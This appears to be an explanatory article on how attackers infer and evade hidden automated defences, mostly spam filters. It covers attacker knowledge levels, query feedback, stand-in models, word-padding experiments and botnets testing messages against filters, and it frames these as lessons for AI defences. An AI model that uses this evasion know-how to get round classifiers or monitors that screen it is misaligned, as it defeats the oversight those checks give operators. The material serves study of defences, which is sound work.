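# How attackers infer and adapt to AI defences they cannot see

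## What an attacker can learn about a defence it cannot see

Automated defences, such as spam filters, malware detectors and the filters that screen requests to AI models, detect, block or report unwanted input or behaviour. Their operators usually keep the inner workings private, since a spammer who knew exactly what a filter measured could write messages that evade it. People who want to get past a hidden defence therefore have to infer how it works by guessing, by sending it something and watching what happens, or by practising on a similar system of their own. The research field that studies these contests is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004, ten years before the subject became popular through the discovery that tiny changes to an image can mislead a neural network.

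### Scores and thresholds

Many defences rely on a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail. A classifier uses features, which are measurable properties of the input. For example, a hypothetical spam filter could score each message on five features. A link to a web domain less than a month old adds 3 points, bulk sending adds 2, and a request for payment adds 2. Being a reply to an earlier message subtracts 2 points, and having a sender in the recipient's address book subtracts 4. The filter blocks any message whose total is above a threshold.

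Real filters get their points from data. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, wrote out the arithmetic for naive Bayes, then the most popular kind of spam filter. Each feature has the weight

log [ P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate) ]

where P(feature | spam) is the share of spam that has the feature. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +3 belongs to a feature eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and a weight of −2 to a feature four times as common in legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because simply adding the weights assumes that, within each class, the features occur independently of one another. A real filter may have hundreds of thousands of features, mostly words, but it still comes down to a list of weights and a threshold.

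Here is what the invented filter does with eight messages at three different thresholds.

| Message | Features present | Score | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: fake shop | new link, bulk, payment | 7 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Spam: phishing page | new link, bulk | 5 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Spam: false invoice | bulk, payment | 4 | blocked | blocked | delivered |
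| Spam: single begging letter | payment | 2 | blocked | delivered | delivered |
| Legitimate: real invoice | bulk, payment | 4 | blocked | blocked | delivered |
| Legitimate: new firm's note to a customer | new link | 3 | blocked | delivered | delivered |
| Legitimate: newsletter | bulk | 2 | blocked | delivered | delivered |
| Legitimate: friend's answer | reply, address book | −6 | delivered | delivered | delivered |

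A harmless message that the filter blocks is a false positive, and a spam message that it lets through is a false negative. At a threshold of 1, the filter has no false negatives but three false positives. At 4, it has no false positives but misses half the spam. At 3, it makes one error of each kind. No threshold classifies all eight messages correctly, because the false invoice and the real one have the same features and so the same score. Biggio and Roli argue more generally that once an attack's features match those of harmless inputs, no learning algorithm can tell the two apart, and the defender needs better features.

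Speed also affects the choice. In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Stein, Chen and Mangla preferred a cruder classifier today, when an attack reaches a thousand users, to one with half the false positive rate tomorrow, when it reaches a hundred thousand.

The phishing message scores 2 points over the threshold of 3. An attacker who knows the weights can use the same arithmetic to work out which changes would lower the score by 2 points. Any other attacker has to find out or guess.

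### Grades of knowledge

Biggio and Roli break an attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced. For the invented filter, these are the old mail used to set the weights, the five properties, the rule that turns counts into points, and the actual numbers. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows all four. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case.

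The grey-box setting covers a wide range of partial knowledge. Typically the attacker knows the features and the type of model but doesn't have the training data or parameters. With black-box access, an attacker can submit inputs and see some response, but can't see the system's inner workings. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

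Biggio and Roli think it is a mistake to say, as some papers do, that black-box attackers have "zero knowledge". Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and so knows roughly what sort of files its makers trained it on. The attacker also needs some idea of the features the detector uses. For example, adding code that never runs does nothing against a detector that only watches what a program does when it runs. With the invented filter, most people would guess without testing that a sender in the address book counts in a message's favour.

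The term "black-box" is also too coarse because it does not specify what a model's interface discloses. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit the explanations some models give for their decisions, separates this from what the attacker knows about the model. Two services may both hide their parameters, but an attacker is in a very different position with one that returns only a verdict than with one that returns a detailed account of which features mattered.

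The least informed attackers may not know whether there is a defence at all. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tests detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first is unaware of the detector, the second knows the scheme and how it was trained but lacks the trained detector, and the third knows everything about it, including its parameters. An attacker between the first two may suspect, without confirmation, that a certain kind of system will inspect the input, and add a countermeasure anyway because doing so takes little effort.

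### Four routes to knowledge

Lowd and Meek distinguish passive attacks, which rely on guesses without feedback from the defence, from active attacks, which the attacker refines by sending test queries and observing the responses. Feedback here means anything that shows the attacker what the defence decided.

A passive attack can start from public information, which is often plentiful. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files for signs of malware. Its developers had published descriptions of 135 of its 202 features, along with the type of classifier and its settings, and one of its training sets was available for download. Guesses can also be much cruder. NIST recounts a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which the attackers cropped, masked or blurred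 images without using any mathematical optimisation.

Test queries give better information but require access. Wittel and Wu pointed out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that a spammer with an account inside the target organisation could use it to test and refine messages. Whether this is worthwhile depends on scale. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable if the result gets 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts. The defender may also notice the queries, which Šrndić and Laskov give as one reason for attackers to work offline and submit only the finished file.

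An attacker working offline needs something to test against. Sometimes the attacker can get a copy of the defence, for instance when it runs on customers' own computers. The threat model in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a paper on malicious code inside shared AI models, includes an attacker who checks each file against scanners before publishing it. Without a copy, the attacker can build or obtain a stand-in model that imitates the hidden defence and test against it privately.

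The remaining way to learn about a hidden defence is through a leak. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the detector, partly because the structure or source code of many detectors is public and partly because attackers can get the rest by inference or by breaking into a network. A leak can take an attacker from black-box access to full access without a single query, so query limits don't protect against it. Oksuz and colleagues make a similar point about explanations that a service produces for one user and that someone else intercepts or steals.

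### Why a stand-in need not be exact

Suppose a spammer trains a stand-in for the invented filter on mail collected elsewhere. The real weights are +3, +2, +2, −2 and −4; the stand-in's are +2, +1, +3, −1 and −5. All five weights differ, but their signs match, so removing a suspicious feature or adding a reassuring one lowers both scores. The spammer does not know how far the real score has fallen, but can allow for that by changing more than the stand-in requires. Biggio and Roli note that attacks aimed well past the boundary, rather than just over it, transfer better between models. NIST reports from several studies that models for the same task tend to have partly similar boundaries, which also helps the spammer.

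In Šrndić and Laskov's experiment on PDFrate, even an inaccurate stand-in helped the attacker. They took 100 malicious files, nearly all of which PDFrate had scored at 100% likely to be malicious, and modified them under four levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, they knew the published features but did not have the training data, and they assumed they did not know the type of classifier. Their stand-in was a different type of model, trained on files they had gathered themselves. It classified only 61% of PDFrate's real training files correctly, where random guessing would have scored 50%. Even so, the files they altered to fool it got a median score of about a third from PDFrate. When they knew the features, the training data and the classifier type, their best attack brought the median down to 28%, only about six percentage points lower.

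The poor stand-in could not predict how well an attack would work. When the researchers used the right type of classifier with the wrong data, their local model gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave the same files 37%. With the right data, the medians were 29% from the local model and 28% from PDFrate. An attacker with a rough stand-in may therefore find changes that help evade the defence but misjudge how well they will work.

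This experiment supports only limited conclusions, because every grade of attacker had substantial knowledge of the features. Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for attacking without that knowledge. More recently, in *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) got most of their test samples past a range of Android malware detectors using only yes-or-no answers and a stand-in model trained on different data.

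### Kinds of feedback

The most revealing response is a full explanation. If the invented filter listed the points behind each decision, one message containing all five features would reveal every weight. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment by Milli and colleagues on copying an image classifier using its gradients, which provide this kind of detail by showing how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Ten queries that returned gradients were as effective as 1,000 that returned only a label.

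If the defence returns a numerical score, an attacker who could switch the five features on and off would need six messages, one with no features and one with each feature alone, to recover all the weights. Even without working out the weights, the attacker can see from the score whether a change helped.

A yes-or-no answer reveals much less than a score. With the threshold at 3, a message with only a payment request and a message with only a new link both get through, and the attacker can't tell that one scores 2 and the other 3. The attacker sees the effect of a single change only if it moves the message across the threshold. This makes yes-or-no feedback slower to exploit, but not safe, since NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

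Delaying a penalty makes it harder for an attacker to tell what triggered it. If a provider suspends an account three days after it sent fifty different messages, the sender learns that something was wrong but not which message triggered the suspension. However, delay can also make a response less effective. Stein and colleagues observe that some of Facebook's responses could run later in batches, but that others, such as those in live chat, had to be immediate to do any good.

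A defence reveals least when it gives no response, and a defender can make that silence misleading. Facebook hid messages sent by suspected phishing accounts from the intended victims but still showed them to the sender, so that the attacker would take longer to notice the failure and change tactics. But complete silence is hard to achieve. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, assumes an attacker who gets no scores but can draw conclusions from the system's indirect reactions to traffic. Such signals can be ambiguous. Wittel and Wu discuss spammers who embed a remotely hosted image to learn when someone opens a message. If the image loads, the spammer knows that something fetched it, but that might have been software, and the filter may still have marked the message.

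### Three things that may be secret

Calling a defence secret can mean that nobody outside knows it exists, that its design is private, or that its current parameters and data are private. A defender can keep one of these secret while disclosing another.

Once a defence visibly blocks something, its existence is hard to hide. A monitor, which watches activity and raises an alarm or triggers a response, can stay unsuspected for longer if the alarm goes only to the defender.

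A defence's design includes its features, the type of model and how scores lead to responses. Stein and colleagues published much of the design of Facebook's defence. One example rule moves a message to the spam folder if it contains a link, a classifier for fake accounts scores it above 0.41 and a classifier for bad web addresses scores it above 0.74. They also advised defenders to favour features that are hard for attackers to change, such as the network addresses they send from, over easy ones such as wording. Such a feature remains partly useful even when attackers know about it, in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if its design is public.

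Parameters and data are easier to replace. Facebook's engineers could load new models and rules without restarting the system, so a threshold an attacker had worked out might soon be out of date. Retraining a classifier on recent examples, including recent attacks, can do the same to an attacker's knowledge of its weights. Defenders can also try to make the current parameters harder to infer. The methods Biggio and Roli list include varying when and where defenders collect training data, combining several classifiers, and adding randomness to the answers. They class these as security through obscurity, which relies on secrecy for protection, and in 2017 they considered it an open question how far randomness hinders an attacker who is building a stand-in. Attackers had already defeated some related defences, which hid the direction in which small changes to an input would alter the model's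 output fastest, by calculating that direction on a stand-in.

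## Spam filters in the laboratory: guessing against testing

Between 2002 and 2005 a few programmers and academics measured how much a spammer gains from feedback. They were well placed to do this because they could run the filters on their own machines, they had plenty of spam, and the filters of the time were little more than a long list of words, each with a number.

### Filters as sums of word weights

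The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter he had built from about 4,000 spam messages and about as many legitimate ones. He counted how often each word occurred in the two collections and turned the counts into a probability that a message containing the word was spam. Words that occurred only in spam got 0.99 and words that occurred only in legitimate mail got 0.01. A word that occurred in neither got 0.4, because Graham reckoned that unfamiliar words are mostly innocent. For each new message, the filter took the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

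P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [ (p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅) ]

The filter treated a message as spam if P was above 0.9. Two words with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 give a P of 0.9997 if there is no other evidence.

Taking logarithms turns this formula into the same kind of sum as in the invented filter above, with each word contributing log₂ [ p / (1 − p) ] points. A word at 0.99 adds 6.6 points, a word at 0.01 subtracts 6.6, and a word at 0.5 adds nothing. The cut-off of 0.9 is equivalent to 3.2 points. An innocent word at 0.01 therefore cancels an incriminating word at 0.99 if both are among the fifteen, wherever they appear in the message.

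On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had no false positives. He argued that spammers who knew exactly how it worked would have to make their messages look like the recipient's ordinary mail, which differs from person to person. Graham received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word was "a kind of password" for reaching him. He wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail. The design could then be public, as his was, while the training data stayed private.

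One spam message in his collection did get through, because it happened to name several programming languages and a friend of his. To repeat this on purpose, a spammer would need to know which words to use. In December 2002, Graham argued that spammers "have no way of figuring out what they are" (quoted in Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*). Experiments over the next three years tested that claim.

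Some of them also covered a second type of filter, called maximum entropy or maxent (statisticians know it as logistic regression). Like naive Bayes, it adds up word weights and compares the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, whereas maxent training adjusts all the weights together until the totals predict the labels on the training mail as well as possible. If two words nearly always appear in the same messages, naive Bayes gives each of them full weight and counts the same evidence twice, but maxent can share the weight between them.

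### Ten thousand messages to one user

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free spam filter POPFile, presented two attacks on it at a conference at MIT in 2004. Both padded a short spam message with random words. He found that 0.04% of the messages got through in the passive attack.

In the active attack, each message also carried a remotely hosted image so the sender could see which messages had arrived. Graham-Cumming used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the random words, and this filter in effect served as a stand-in for the one under attack. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past that user's filter.

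Few people would have guessed the words, which included the names of an English county and a hotel chain. The programmer Tim Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, supposed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in the county and stayed at one of the chain's hotels. Peters added that the words carried no weight in his own filter, so a spammer would have to repeat the process for each recipient.

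Graham was right about random guessing, but feedback gave spammers a way to find the private words. Another participant in the same online discussion suggested that a spammer could skip the 10,000 messages and take words from the target's public web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried this. His filter counted around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address online as purely legitimate. He judged the method practical but less effective than feedback. He gave no delivery rate for it, so how far it improves on 0.04% is unknown. The attack is passive, and it uses information that Graham had assumed spammers could not get.

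The obvious remedy was to cut off the feedback. Graham-Cumming recommended disabling remote images and stopping the delivery-failure notices and mail server errors that tell a sender what happened to a message. The software developer Jeff Atwood pointed out in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that a Windows XP update had just made Outlook Express automatically block images from anyone outside the user's address book. Microsoft's stated concern was that spammers used such images to confirm which addresses were active, but blocking them also protected against this kind of attack.

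Graham-Cumming wrote that preventing all feedback defeats an active attack "trivially". That seems right for filters trained on one person's mail. It is less convincing where many people share a filter, because a spammer can open an account behind the same filter and see which messages reach the inbox. Wittel and Wu wrote that the attack took too much effort for one victim but might be worthwhile against a large group whose filters had the same configuration.

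### The same words against two filters

Wittel and Wu's own experiment in 2004 used no feedback. They took one very short spam message and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. Some versions used random dictionary words, and others used words from a list of common English words, after the researchers had removed any that looked typical of spam. They ran every version through two free filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, which they had trained on public collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

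CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also class a message as "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common words added, it classed 984 of the 1,000 messages as unsure and the other 16 as spam. With 100 words it classed 943 as legitimate, and with 200 or more, all of them. Dictionary words also worked against SpamBayes, but it took about four times as many.

The common words tended to raise a message's spam score in CRM114. Wittel and Wu suggested that the filter had found suspicious sequences in the added text. CRM114 looks at patterns of several words (Graham, 2003, *So Far, So Good*), and common words in random order make uncommon phrases. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the researchers had also trained the two filters differently. They trained SpamBayes on all 6,000 messages and CRM114 only on those it got wrong, as its documentation recommended.

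The result puzzled the developers of SpamBayes, who expected common words to be close to neutral. One of them, Tony Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the test with the same message and source of common words. His objections to the original test included that its legitimate mail and spam came from different sources, and that the test message had lost nearly all its headers, the lines of technical data that show, among other things, which servers a message passed through. In the same discussion, Kenny Pitt (2004) suspected that a public collection of legitimate mail contained many more common words than one person's inbox would.

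Meyer's results support Pitt's suspicion. The table shows what happened to 1,000 versions of the message with 100 common words added. The first two rows are Wittel and Wu's and the last two are Meyer's.

| Filter | Training mail | Spam | Unsure | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM114 | public collections | 1,000 | – | 0 |
| SpamBayes | public collections | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| SpamBayes (repeat) | public collections | 0 | 219 | 781 |
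| SpamBayes (repeat) | Meyer's own mail | 505 | 495 | 0 |

When Meyer trained SpamBayes on his own mail, not one message passed as legitimate, at any length or under any of the three training methods he tried. SpamBayes marked many as unsure, in one case 903 out of 1,000, so the padding still had some effect. This was one person's mailbox, and the original message started with a higher spam score there than with the public mail. Still, Meyer had changed only the training mail, and the attack had mostly succeeded when he used the public mail.

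Graham had predicted something like this in 2002, when he wrote that spammers would find it harder to tune their messages if people used many different filters. Wittel and Wu agreed that a "mono-culture" of filters is easier to attack. The figures suggest that variety can come from the training data as well as the software, which makes it easy to get, since every user with a personal filter supplies some. With varied filters, a spammer can't be sure that a message that passes one will pass the rest. Variety doesn't protect everyone, though, because a spammer who sends the same padded message to a million people doesn't need to reach any particular one of them, and will still get through to those with a susceptible filter.

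### Words against queries at Hotmail

Lowd and Meek studied the question on a larger scale in 2005, comparing guessing with testing on the same filters. Their data came from Hotmail, where volunteers labelled some of the messages they received as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maxent filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 that other users received in the first week of that month. Each volunteer had labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, as Graham had advised, so everyone shared the same two.

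Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which would be intolerable in practice. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam one. Lowd and Meek attributed part of the 10% to volunteers who had labelled messages wrongly. They also tried a rate of 5% and found the filters easier to attack, which makes sense because a filter that blocks less legitimate mail has a higher threshold, so the typical spam message's score doesn't have to fall as far to get through. In this respect, at least, the unrealistic setting probably made the attacks look weaker than they would have been.

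To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 point above the threshold. Any set of added words whose weights total −1 then gets half the blocked spam through. For example, an attacker whose words have an average weight of −0.02 needs 50 of them.

The passive attacks used only public text. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Adding the most frequent words in ordinary English helped, but so weakly that most lists would have needed more than 1,000 words per message. Choosing words that are far more common in ordinary English than in spam worked much better. Lowd and Meek built four such lists by comparing a public archive of spam with Reuters news articles from 1987, written English, spoken English, and posts from the discussion network Usenet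 in 1992. This method is close to how naive Bayes sets its weights, so each list roughly approximated the filter. With the best list, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent.

Those two figures overstate how well a passive attacker is likely to do, because an attacker without feedback can't tell which list is best. Of the four lists, the one from news articles was the best against naive Bayes but the worst against maxent, where it took 735 words. The Usenet list was the best against maxent, at 149 words, but the worst against naive Bayes, at 257. A spammer who didn't know which type of filter Hotmail used could easily have picked the wrong list.

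In the active attacks, the researchers could send test queries and get yes-or-no answers. Because the answer changes only when a message crosses the threshold, both attacks began by finding a message so close to it that a single word could change the answer. The attack that used fewer queries then collected any words that helped. The more thorough one also compared words with one another and kept the strongest. The table shows how many words had to be added to get half the blocked spam through, and how many queries it took on average to find them.

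| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maxent: words | Maxent: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, cheaper | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, more thorough | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The first few thousand queries gave the spammer most of the benefit. Against maxent, the first 4,000 or so reduced the number of words the spammer had to add by 129, and the next 65,000 reduced it by only 11 more. Against naive Bayes, about 3,000 queries reduced it by 53 words, and a further 59,000 by another 30. A query limit that stopped only the more thorough attack would therefore have left the spammer with most of the gain. The less thorough attack could need even fewer queries, since in over 60% of trials it found 100 useful words in fewer than 1,000.

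Lowd and Meek ran these experiments offline, on filters they had trained. Every query got an immediate and reliable answer, and no provider was watching for thousands of nearly identical test messages. A real spammer would have needed an account behind the filter and a way to check which messages reached it. The query counts are therefore best read as the number needed under ideal conditions.

The filters are also old, and so is measuring an attack by the number of words it adds. Lowd and Meek considered detecting the attacks by looking for lists of unrelated words, but noted that a spammer could hide the words in plausible text found online or generated with a language model. In 2003, Graham thought the only strategy likely to succeed was to rewrite the whole message in less suspicious language. He expected the work to deter spammers because their software couldn't do it. "It would take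 AI to do that," he wrote. Large language models (LLMs) can now rewrite a message this way in seconds.

### Why the more accurate filter was weaker

Without an attack, the maxent filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But the thorough attack needed only 9 words to defeat maxent, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

The reason is how the two filters distributed their weights. On the rescaled measure, the strongest sign of legitimate mail in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13, or 13% of what it takes to get the median blocked message through. The strongest in the maxent filter had a weight of −0.63. The average negative weights were almost the same, at about −0.024 and −0.023. But maxent had more features with very large weights, so an attacker who can find those features needs very few of them.

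These words are hard to find without feedback. Passive attackers did somewhat worse against maxent than against naive Bayes, because word frequencies in public text are a poor guide to which words maxent training will weight heavily. Test queries identify those words directly. A provider that had tested the two filters only against guesswork would have had good reason to choose maxent, even though it was easier to beat for an attacker with an account and a few thousand messages.

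Lowd and Meek tried to correct this by training another maxent filter with a heavier penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the new filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. A stronger penalty might have closed the gap but reduced accuracy on ordinary mail. The defender has to trade performance against current spam for resistance to an attacker who may never appear.

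### Noise and retraining

One possible defence is for the filter to return the wrong verdict at random some of the time. This would defeat the two active attacks as Lowd and Meek wrote them, but they doubted it would help for long, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, an attacker who sends every test message five times and takes the majority verdict will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The attack that needs fewer queries would then take about 15,000 against naive Bayes instead of about 3,000, while the filter would misclassify a tenth of everyone's mail that it would otherwise have got right.

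A subtler version adds errors only near the threshold, where they do less damage to ordinary mail. Lowd and Meek objected that an attacker could then infer from inconsistent answers that a message was close to the threshold. The active attacks start by finding such a message. Lowd and Meek argued these points without running an experiment.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their test messages in half and padded each spam message in the first half with words from the active attacks until it got through or contained 100 added words. They retrained the filters with these messages included, giving them extra weight, and then attacked the second half with the same word lists. The table compares the amount of spam blocked with the amount the original filters blocked when there was no attack.

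| Filter and attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, cheaper | 62.5% less | 0.02% more |
| Naive Bayes, more thorough | 87.2% less | 1.4% more |
| Maxent, cheaper | 99.8% less | 0.3% more |
| Maxent, more thorough | 99.9% less | 0.15% less |

Retraining restored nearly all of the filters' lost performance, even for the maxent filter, which had been blocking almost nothing. The retrained filters also blocked slightly more of the unpadded spam than before. Once the training data included the padded messages, the words the spammer had chosen no longer counted as evidence of legitimate mail.

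The conditions favoured the retrained filters, however. The filters faced only the old word lists, and Lowd and Meek did not let the attacker query them again to find new words. They also gave the padded messages whatever extra weight worked best on the test data. Retraining also requires labelled examples of the attack. Hotmail had an unusually large supply of labelled messages, with volunteers classifying tens of thousands a day, according to conference notes published by the open-source software foundation Apache (2004). Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's operators can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words, but their experiment does not test that assumption.

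Retraining can also make a filter misclassify legitimate mail, because spammers borrow words that other people use. Graham-Cumming recounts an experiment in which both the training and the test mail included spam padded with common English words. The filter's precision, the share of messages it classed as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one version and from 94% to 84% in another. Lowd and Meek's retraining figures cover only blocked spam, so they don't show whether their filters also lost precision.

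An attacker may also target the retraining itself. In 2006 Graham-Cumming tested a filter that automatically retrained on every message it received, treating its own classifications as correct. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, which diluted the statistics for the real spam words. The share of ordinary spam the filter caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. He needed 341,700 of these decoys to get 101 spam messages through, and he called the attack impractical. An operator can also block it easily by deleting rare words from the filter's database or by not letting the filter train on its own classifications.

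## Working spammers and the mail providers

The laboratory experiments with added words showed how much a spammer could gain by testing a filter. Finding out whether spammers actually tested filters is harder, because a mail provider sees only the messages that arrive. Between 2007 and 2010, two groups of researchers studied spam from the sender's side. One group joined a spam-sending network, and the other obtained the servers that ran one.

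### Inside the Storm botnet

By then, most spam came from botnets, networks of ordinary computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. Storm, which appeared in 2006, was one of the largest by 2007. Some of its infected machines, called workers, sent the spam. Others, called proxies, passed instructions from the operators' servers to the workers and carried reports back.

*On the Spam Campaign Trail* (Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, 2008) describes how the researchers worked out Storm's communication protocol and ran 16 infected virtual machines for about six weeks. Some of these machines became proxies, so real workers fetched their instructions through them. A separate program imitated extra workers and repeatedly requested the latest instructions. Each batch of instructions contained message templates, lists of words and links to fill their gaps, and about 1,000 email addresses.

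When a worker finished, it sent back a delivery report listing the addresses that had accepted the message and an error code for each one that had not. About a sixth of the attempts succeeded. The operators therefore received a great deal of feedback, but little of it concerned the wording of their messages, because only about 4% of attempts failed while the sending computer was transmitting the text. Many more failed earlier, for instance because the receiving server did not begin the exchange normally (28%) or rejected the stated sender (14%).

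A delivery report also doesn't show what a provider does with a message after accepting it. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured this by adding the researchers' own Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail accounts to the address lists that passed through their proxies. The researchers deleted those accounts from the returning reports so that the operators would not notice. In a campaign for an online pharmacy, mail servers accepted about 24% of all messages. About 7 in 100,000 of the messages sent to the researchers' Gmail accounts reached the inbox, compared with about 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. The researchers warned against using one campaign to rank the providers. Hotmail refused most Storm spam outright, whereas Gmail accepted a significant share and then filed it as junk, so the operators' records counted many of the messages Gmail had junked as successful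 deliveries.

Test accounts can supply that information. In their first study, Kreibich and colleagues found a template that Storm sent to only four addresses, all at large mail providers. A few hours later, Storm sent a modified version to the same four addresses. The researchers speculated that the operator was testing new campaigns against the providers' filters. They kept the details vague because of a police investigation.

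*Spamcraft* (2009), by the same team, reported on ten months of observation and identified 188 separate campaign runs. Nine of these went to at least ten times fewer addresses than the rest, and the researchers believed that they were brief tests of whether messages got past filters. The small runs shared a numbered channel that Storm used for nothing else, although one German stock scam, sent to 463 addresses, looked more like a mistake. The nine runs are less than 5% of the total, but that may understate the amount of testing, because an operator could also send a test message from an ordinary computer and the researchers would not have seen it. However, the researchers inferred the purpose of these runs from their size and pattern, and had no record of what the operators intended.

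*Spamcraft*, the longer study, also found that the pharmacy campaign used 69,902 distinct templates over 241 days but only ten different message bodies. Nearly all the variation came from a serial number in a technical header, which the operators had to write into each template because Storm's template language could not generate it. This corrected an impression left by the team's 2008 study, which had counted more than 170,000 templates, about 22,000 of them distinct, and taken this as a sign that spammers were constantly tuning their messages against filters.

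Storm varied its messages by picking words and links at random from its lists. This passive attack makes copies harder for a filter to recognise. The researchers concluded that spammers operated on a huge scale "without requiring truly sophisticated mechanisms".

### Cutwail's private test filter

A second botnet, Cutwail, provides direct evidence of testing. By one estimate, it sent 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. Its operators rented it out through a web interface in Russian and English. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes 16 servers that the operators had used, which hosting companies let the researchers access in August 2010. The servers contained the source code, detailed statistics and an instruction manual.

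Each control server ran a copy of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that adds up points for suspicious characteristics. When a customer finished a template, the software ran it through SpamAssassin, and the customer could rework it until it passed. SpamAssassin served as a stand-in for the filters that would later check the message.

A message that passes SpamAssassin may still be blocked by a large provider with its own filter and training data. Prices on Spamdot.biz, a private forum for spammers, suggest that this happened often. Email addresses at free services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for about half as much as others. Stone-Gross and colleagues attributed the lower price to those services' better filters.

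Cutwail's own records covered about 1.7 trillion attempted deliveries, of which mail servers accepted 30.3%. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the errors, and blacklisting of the sending computer caused 16.9%. Some mail servers (3.5%) notified the sender that they had flagged the content as spam, the kind of feedback Graham-Cumming had advised operators to switch off.

Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues (2014) translated the manual from Russian in *The Tricks of the Trade*. The manual advised customers to keep each run short, so that filters would have less time to update, and to make messages look like friendly personal notes. Some of its other advice was wrong. It recommended having 2,000 to 3,000 infected computers online at once, but its own formula gave 6,000 with the software's default settings. Customers used about 2,500 on average. The researchers concluded that successful spammers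 relied more on experience than on the manual. The faulty formulas concerned sending speed, not filters, but they show that attackers' written advice can be unreliable even when they sell it.

### What the providers saw

The account from Hotmail suggests that spammers did more testing than the researchers saw at Storm. Drawing on Microsoft's experience of running the service, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) wrote in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* that spammers easily obtained Hotmail accounts and might send test messages repeatedly until they understood how to beat a filter. Some also watched their test accounts during a bulk run and changed the messages while it was under way. These spammers were carrying out, against the live service, the active attack that Lowd and Meek simulated with Hotmail's mail. Goodman and his colleagues do not say how many spammers worked this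 way. They report that some anti-spam techniques performed well on years of old mail, but that spammers had adapted within a week of Hotmail deploying them.

Spammers' use of two tricks shows this adaptation. Both hid suspicious words from the filter while displaying them normally to the reader. The first replaced ordinary letters with character codes and appeared in 5% of spam sent to Hotmail in 2003. Legitimate senders rarely do this, so the trick itself was easy to detect. After Hotmail and other providers began detecting it, its share fell to 0% in 2004. The second trick broke words up with invisible formatting. It had many variations, some hard to detect, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

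The filter developer Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, explained why tricks like these had become popular. In his experience, adding random words or passages from books was a waste of time. Spammers' newer tricks instead exploited the parser, the part of a filter that splits a message into words, though he did not know whether they were targeting it deliberately. The developer writes the parser's rules in advance, so it works the same way in every copy of the program, and a spammer can find its weaknesses by trial and error. This limits the protection that personal training data gave in the laboratory. Users may have different word weights, but if they run the same program, a trick that stops it from recognising the words will work on all of them.

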